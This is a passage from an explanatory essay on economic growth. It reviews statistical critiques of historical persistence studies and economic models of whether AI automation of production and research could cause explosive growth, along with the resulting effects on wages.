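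The error can be very large. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper of the same name, simulated 250 towns with two unrelated characteristics. A standard test should find a significant relation in about 5% of such simulations, but it found one in 38%. Neighbouring towns were so similar that all 250 together gave about as much information about an average as 12 independent towns would.

In his first paper, Kelly replaced the historical variables in well-known studies with random patterns with realistic hills and valleys. Only about a quarter of the 27 studies he examined held up well, including those of colonies and slave trades. Random patterns did better than the real variable in less than 1% of simulations for settler deaths, 1% for slave exports and 3% for the reversal of fortune. The figure was 17% for Ashraf and Galor's test of the Malthusian model, so the link between early farming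 and dense population is less certain than it first appeared.

The 2024 paper was much more critical. Conley and Kelly first added simple controls for geography, such as a country's region of the world. In their full correction, they instead allowed for smooth trends across the map and divided places into a few large groups, usually four, whose members could resemble one another in any way. The table gives p-values, the probability of finding a relation at least as strong as the one observed if none existed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

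| Relation tested | Countries | Original p-value | With simple controls | With full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settler deaths and property protection | 64 | below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Towns in 1500 and present income | 40 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Slave exports and present income | 52 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Technology in 1000 BC and present income | 105 | 0.002 | 0.83 | 0.23 |

The results of only two of the 30 studies tested remained significant at the 5% level. In two-thirds of the studies where areas could be compared, the estimated effect had the opposite sign in at least one area.

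But a high p-value does not show that history had no effect. With four groups, an estimate must be 3.2 times its standard error, rather than the usual two, to count as significant, so the test can easily miss a real effect. Conley and Kelly acknowledge that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

Unlike most of the other results, the two colonial ones failed mainly because the new tests removed broad differences between parts of the world. Kelly had found little sign that neighbouring countries distorted them. If settler deaths led to bad government across most of tropical Africa, comparing African countries only with one another removes much of the effect. But if we keep the differences between regions, the result depends heavily on a handful of regions that differ in many other ways, a problem no statistical correction can solve.

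Nunn's result holds with the simple controls. Conley and Kelly consider a less demanding version of the full correction adequate in this case, and it gives a p-value of 0.09. They also added malaria to his controls, so their treatment of neighbours does not explain all of the weakening. The result for technology in 1000 BC is the least convincing of the four because it changes so much with the method and is so hard to explain.

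Voth disputed the early statistical criticism and concluded that persistence is real, although he agrees that researchers often identify the wrong cause or try many variables until one works. Studies of migrants provide some of the better evidence for persistence. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans from areas with heavy slave-raiding trust other people less even after moving away, so present conditions in those areas cannot be the whole explanation. Voth notes, however, that people who grew up poor may have learned distrust before they left.

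Felipe Valencia Caicedo found that education levels are higher today near former Jesuit missions in South America, even though the Jesuits had to leave in the eighteenth century. He found no such pattern near Franciscan missions, which makes it less likely that missionaries simply chose good locations. However, the relation between literacy and distance from a Jesuit mission is also no longer statistically significant in Conley and Kelly's test, where its p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.51.

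The two sides now seem closer on method. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) provides software, based on work by the economists Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson, for detecting and correcting an extreme form of the problem, in which differences between places accumulate with distance like the steps of a random walk. This should make new false findings less common, but it does not settle which historical findings are true.

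### Differences between countries and the fate of the world

Suppose every one of these effects is real. They would show that history influences which countries are rich, but hardly whether the whole world could have stayed poor. In simplified form, the studies estimate

ln *y* = *c* + *b* × *h* + other influences

where *y* is a country's income today, *h* measures its past, such as the number of people it lost to slavers, and *b* is the effect of that past. Everything that raises or lowers all incomes equally is in *c*. If nobody had started an industrial revolution, *c* would be much lower, but *b* could be exactly the same. Comparing countries can reveal *b*. It cannot reveal what else *c* might have been, because all the countries belong to the same world.

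Large values of *b* are also compatible with the view that growth was inevitable. Galor argues that present inequality mostly reflects when countries began to grow, not how fast they grew afterwards. If modern growth raises incomes by 2% a year, a country that starts growing 20 years later than another will be about a third poorer, which is roughly the gap Nunn attributes to a one-standard-deviation difference in slave exports. The sevenfold gap between Nigeria and Chile corresponds to a delay of only about a century.

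The speed at which poor countries later caught up is also weak evidence of how easily the first country could have escaped stagnation. The later countries could import machines and ideas from richer ones, which would not have been possible in a wholly stagnant world.

Recovery after a shock does not show that growth was inevitable, because stagnation can also be a stable state. English wages rose after the Black Death but eventually fell back to roughly their earlier level, so the economy's recovery from the plague left workers about as poor as they had been before it.

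## Whether AI could bring another abrupt rise in growth

The demographic transition probably stopped growth from accelerating by breaking the loop between population and ideas. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do work that used to require human thought, could restore it. Countries no longer have more children as they get richer, but they can build more machines. If machines could do everything workers do, including research, extra output could again lead to extra workers and extra ideas. Building a machine also takes much less time than raising a child.

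### Early estimates

Davidson (2021) set out this argument in detail in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He dates the break in the loop to around 1880. He attributes the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition rather than a shortage of ideas, because the usual models imply that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to rise with output.

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. He estimated a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century, and a more than one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. The chance of both is therefore more than 10%.

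Economists were much more doubtful. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI.

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated about a 50% chance that growth would become at least ten times faster if AI matched people at all mental work this century, according to Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. This is closer to Davidson's 10% than it looks, because his estimate allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives.

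### When machines can build machines

At present, extra machines soon become less useful because nobody is free to run them. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops until everyone has one. If machines need no workers, this limit disappears, and output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*

where *Y* is yearly output, *K* is the stock of machines and other capital, and *A* is what each unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share *s* of output, they add *sAK* to the stock every year. Capital and output therefore both grow at the rate *sA*, minus whatever share of the capital wears out.

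Growth is fast only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce. A machine that costs $50,000 and produces $50,000 worth of goods a year has an *A* of 1. If people invest 25% of output and 10% of the machines wear out every year, the economy grows by 15% a year. If the same machine costs $200,000, *A* is 0.25, and investment adds new machines equal to only 6.25% of the existing stock each year, which is not enough to replace the 10% that wear out.

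When technology improves, *A* rises and so does the growth rate. If *A* rises by 2% a year, *sA* doubles every 35 years. The growth rate then rises without limit, but unlike in Kremer's loop, output never becomes infinite at a finite date.

In a revised version of their review, which the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2026, Trammell and Korinek explain why full automation could come even if machines stopped improving. As an economy accumulates capital, wages rise, and employers become willing to pay more for a machine that replaces a worker. If capital earns a third of income, building such a machine becomes profitable once it costs less than twice the existing capital per worker, or $400,000 in an economy with $200,000 of capital per worker. This resembles the switch from farms to factories in Hansen and Prescott's model.

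Land and natural resources still limit growth, but much less than they did in farming economies. Trammell and Korinek find that the stock of machines would grow like a Malthusian population, at the rate of productivity growth divided by the exponent on land. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income. If the exponent is 0.05 and productivity grows by 1% a year, the stock of machines would grow by 20% a year.

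This assumes that the resource share stays low, which could not last forever. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface. If energy use grew by 20% a year, it would match that supply in about 47 years. Resources could eventually stop very rapid growth, but probably only after the economy had become enormously larger.

### When AI does the research

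AI could also speed up growth by improving itself, even if people still did most other work. A simple model of AI research on a fixed stock of hardware is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*φ* × (*A* × *C*)^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers one unit of hardware can run, and d*A*/d*t* is its rate of improvement. *C* is the amount of hardware, so *A* × *C* is the number of AI researchers. The exponent *λ* measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. It is high if earlier discoveries provide better tools, and low or negative if researchers have already found the easy improvements.

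Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

*A*^(*φ*+*λ*−1) × *C*^*λ*

With hardware fixed, this rises with *A* only if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months and *λ* is 0.6.

- **If *φ* is 0.6,** the sum is 1.2. The next doublings take 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, and the tenth takes only 3.4. The formula reaches infinity after less than eight years.
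- **If *φ* is 0.2,** the sum is 0.8. The next doublings take 13.8 and 15.8 months, and the tenth takes about three and a half years. Software keeps improving, but ever more slowly.

Growth stays constant only if the sum is exactly 1. Davidson points out that most theories of steady growth require a coincidence like this. He thinks growth was most likely steady over the past century because ideas became harder to find while the number of researchers grew exponentially. If so, replacing that slow growth in researchers with a rapid expansion of AI researchers could have a large effect.

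Software research would accelerate only if the ratio of *λ* to 1 − *φ* is greater than 1. This ratio is roughly the rate at which technology has improved divided by the rate at which research effort has grown. The next table shows estimates that Trammell and Korinek collected.

| Area of research | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 |
| Whole economy, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | about 3/5 |
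| AI software | above 1 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

The figure for semiconductors is based on the research workforce growing only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency. It is too high if chip designers benefited from progress in other industries. The figure for AI software has a similar weakness, because the hardware researchers had for experiments was also growing rapidly while software improved.

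Being slightly above the threshold is enough to produce a large acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses values that give an exponent of 0.39 in the growth rate. The growth rate then rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings of software quality. Because each doubling is quicker than the last, all of them together take less than four times as long as the first.

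Higher output can also fund more hardware, which makes acceleration easier. If capital earns a third of income and people still do much of the ordinary work, the ratio only has to exceed two thirds. If machines do all the ordinary work as well, any ratio above zero is enough. The estimates for the whole economy therefore suggest that automating research alone would not cause explosive growth, but automating research and production together would.

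Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these loops in one model, where progress in one field also helps research in others. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to other tasks fast enough.

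The simulation's accuracy depends on its estimates of returns to research, which are based on a world in which people did the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, including economic feedback, to future work. Most such models also measure software only by its efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this ignores the difference between doing the same tasks with fewer resources and becoming able to do new ones. For example, a million copies of a program that can write code but cannot choose a good experiment may still have to wait for someone else to choose one.

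There may also be a limit to how much research can be done in parallel. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the previous one, no number of researchers can do more than twelve in a year. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual models are implausible because they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though probably later.

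Creative destruction might also discourage companies from investing in faster research, since few new products would earn back their cost if better ones arrived every week. This is a weaker obstacle than a physical limit, because governments or the makers of AI could pay for research that competing companies would not fund.

### Tasks that stay slow

The main argument against an explosion in growth is that it would be limited by what economists call weak links, which are tasks that output depends on and that other tasks cannot easily replace. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Although computers can invert matrices almost instantly, people still have to decide which ones to invert.

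How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.5. At that elasticity, if tasks that account for a share *v* of spending become free and unlimited, output rises to 1/(1 − *v*) times its old level. If the workers and machines that did those tasks also move to the remaining ones, output rises to 1/(1 − *v*)² times its old level.

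| Share of tasks that become free | Output if nobody changes task | Output if all resources move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Because of weak links, automating the first tasks raises output only a little, while automating the last ones raises it enormously. Even an unlimited supply of a service that makes up 2% of the economy would make people only a few per cent richer. But raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% has a larger effect than all the automation before it. So the dispute is mainly about how quickly AI would take over the last tasks.

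In the same model, if capital is plentiful, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year raises output per worker by about 2% a year, close to the rate in rich countries since the late nineteenth century. Growth of 30% a year requires automating about 12% of the remaining tasks each year, or half of them in a little over five years.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American data to estimate how much automation has contributed to productivity growth. They find that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because they asked ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

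They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth accelerates for at least another 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. That still takes more than thirty years, because income explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an earlier version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case, but expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier. Jones and Tonetti's fast example from the past, the computer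 industry, doesn't set an upper limit, because designing chips still required thousands of engineers, whom AI might replace.

The work of Korinek and Jones also shows how much results can differ when the same economists change their assumptions. Korinek co-wrote both the paper with the six-year explosion and the scenarios paper. In the scenarios paper, faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030, even in the most extreme case. Research in the scenarios depends on physical tasks that AI does not speed up, and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues therefore say their estimate is probably a lower bound.

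### Large or sudden?

A change in growth can be very large without being sudden. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation ends in infinite income, but people would have decades to notice the acceleration. Growth would rise suddenly only if the fast-growing part of the economy became a large share of it within a few years.

Paul Christiano, who defended the idea that growth accelerated continuously through history, gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. At first it is so small that its growth hardly affects total output. The next table assumes that the sector starts at 1% of output and doubles every 18 months, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

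| Year | Automated sector's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 4% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 12% | 9.6% |
| 9 | 33% | 21% |
| 12 | 64% | 39% |
| 15 | 87% | 51% |

Overall growth rises about tenfold in twelve years, although each part of the economy keeps growing at its own constant rate. If the automated sector had started at 0.1% of output, the same rise would have come only about five years later. Aggregate data would show a jump between growth regimes, but anyone who followed the automated sector could have predicted it.

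However, the example only works if the sector can keep selling what it makes. If its products depend on other goods that remain scarce, their prices fall as their quantity rises, and the sector's share of spending may not grow. For instance, the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips doubled about every ten months for six years, a nearly 150-fold increase. Yet Americans still spend less than 2% of national output on information processing equipment.

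A sector that accounts for most of total output therefore has to make most of what it needs, including buildings, mines, power stations and more machines. A power station takes years to build, even though software can spread around the world in an afternoon. Physical work also requires robots, which have improved more slowly than software. If the automated sector has to buy a tenth of its inputs from people who cannot expand production quickly, those inputs become more expensive and slow the sector's growth.

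Regulation and slow adoption could delay it further. Governments may restrict AI in medicine, transport or banking, and many customers may prefer a human doctor or teacher. Companies also have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others on a "J-curve", in which companies first spend heavily on reorganising and measured gains come later.

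Davidson replies that people would have huge incentives to remove such obstacles, and that one willing country might be enough. China's economy grew by about 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, and some companies grow by 30% a year. He thinks there is less than a 50% chance that a bottleneck prevents 30% growth, but says he has spent little time on the question. The comparison with China is only moderately helpful, because China could import machines and methods that already existed. A single country would still depend on others for metals, chips and customers unless it could make almost everything itself.

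Korinek and colleagues provide a useful middle case in their scenarios for the United States. They assume in every scenario that AI takes over only mental tasks, and they don't estimate how likely each scenario is.

| Scenario | Output in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030, and output then grows by 15% a year. Such growth would be an extraordinary break with the past, even without robots or an explosion in research. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do, and the median answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, although the paper's modest scenario is close to the estimates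 of economists who doubt that AI will soon have large effects.

### What growth looked like in late 2026

AI had not yet visibly accelerated the world economy, which was still growing by 3% to 3.5% a year. You On AI Field Guide's *The Economics of Transformative AI* reports Brynjolfsson's claim that American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025. That would be a good year, but productivity grew about as fast during the internet boom around 2000, and the faster growth did not last.

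The economist William Nordhaus proposed several signs that a growth explosion was approaching, such as a rapid rise in the share of capital that consists of information technology. Trammell and Korinek write that his tests, updated to 2025, still show no such signs. Workers and machines still complement each other in the data, so more machines alone cannot yet sustain growth. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market as fairly muted so far, despite its rapid spread. An early study that Ruan cites found that workers quickly adopted chatbots but their earnings and recorded hours barely changed.

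Research was changing faster. Trammell and Korinek report that computing and other capital account for a rapidly growing share of the cost of AI research. The evaluation group METR found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips available in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

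Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, forecast a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark saw a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of that year. Both know the technology well, but their companies benefit when investors believe such forecasts.

Slow growth in 2026 is good evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by then, but weak evidence about whether it will by 2030. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change comes after 2027. Trammell and Korinek add that, under the theory that research will be automated first, ordinary economic data would show very little warning. This makes the theory hard to refute, so the speed of AI research and the share of tasks that still need people are better tests than output alone.

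Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a more confident conclusion from Jones's essay. Its forecast is reasonable if automation continues at its past pace. But Jones writes that acceleration is possible, and we cannot tell from the argument about weak links how long it will be before machines can do the remaining tasks.

### Malthusian wages for machine workers

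If machine workers multiply quickly, the Malthusian model could apply to wages again. Just as population grew whenever income was above the level that kept population constant, investors would build machine workers whenever one earned more than it cost. People doing the same work would have to compete with them.

For example, suppose a machine costs $40,000 and lasts ten years. Each year, its owner needs $4,000 toward replacing it, $4,000 for power and repairs, and $2,000 for a 5% return. No employer would pay a person more than $10,000 a year for the same work. If the price of the machine falls to $10,000, that limit falls to $5,500. As machines become even cheaper to build, wages approach the $4,000 cost of power and repairs. Unlike a Malthusian wage, which had to feed a family, this wage could fall below what one person needs to survive.

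Several forces work against such a fall. During very rapid growth, investors would demand a much higher return. If they wanted 25% instead of 5%, the $40,000 machine would cost $18,000 a year. Adding machine workers also doesn't necessarily lower wages. If a city doubles its workers, workshops and tools, each worker can produce as much as before. But wages fall if land or other resources are scarce, or if machine workers become so cheap that investors stop buying tools for people.

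Trammell and Korinek work out when the second of these happens if machines can fully replace people. If equipment earns a third of income, wages fall when the number of machine workers a given sum can buy grows more than three times as fast as overall productivity. If that number grew by 10% a year, for example, productivity would have to grow by more than 3.3% a year to keep wages from falling.

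People may also remain better than machines at some work, or customers may want a person to do it. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the supervision of AI. If machines and people differ even slightly in what they do well, a huge increase in machines can raise wages by making the remaining human contribution more valuable. When natural resources earn 5% of income and only machines improve, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. That limit is very high, but the elasticity would exceed it if machines could do everything as well as people.

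Scarce tasks that still need people may protect wages only for a while. In a study by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first rise as machines take over some tasks and then fall as they take over the last ones. The benefits are also uneven. In the extreme scenario for 2030, wages in office and professional jobs end up 11.5% below their path without AI, while wages in other jobs end up 34% above it. Nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed. Moving to a better-paid occupation might take years, for example if an accountant retrains as an electrician.

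Even if wages were low, people could still have high incomes from machines they own. A medieval peasant who owned his land similarly kept the rent as well as the reward for his work. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% while output rises by 32%, so total wages are about 1% lower than without AI and the owners of capital receive all the gain. If output per person later rose tenfold and labour's share fell to 1%, average income from work would be a sixth of today's, but average income from capital would be about 25 times today's.

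The main difference from Malthusian stagnation is that machines would take over labour without consuming the extra output, apart from what they needed for power and repairs. People could therefore become much richer as long as their numbers did not rise as quickly as output. Who benefited would depend on who owned the machines. Today, households that live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than those that live on capital, so ownership would probably not spread widely without taxes, public investment funds or some other way of sharing it.

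### How much history can tell us about AI

One could object that this has little to do with people in 10,000 BC. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that forecasts of a transformation by AI often rest on disputed assumptions about the direction of history, which knowledge of computers cannot settle. They mention the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Von Foerster's formula reached infinity in 2026, and Roodman's median date is 2047.

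The failed predictions are good reason to distrust extrapolated curves, including Hanson's, but they do not refute the argument about machine workers. Adams assumed that a trend would continue, whereas Davidson explains why it stopped and gives a condition under which it could resume. Davidson also shows that ordinary models of the past century predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour.

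The argument about machines building more machines depends less on history than the argument about research. If machines can cheaply build and run more machines, output grows quickly even if Kremer was entirely wrong about population and ideas. The argument about research assumes that more researchers keep producing more ideas, and history offers only weak evidence for this. Crafts and Mills found no sign in England that a larger population sped up technical progress, and the early data are too poor to show whether world growth accelerated before 1500. Even a perfect record would describe people who learned slowly, shared ideas by travelling and died with most of what they knew, whereas software that copies itself could have very different values of *φ* and *λ*. Experiments on AI research would therefore provide much better estimates than ancient population figures.
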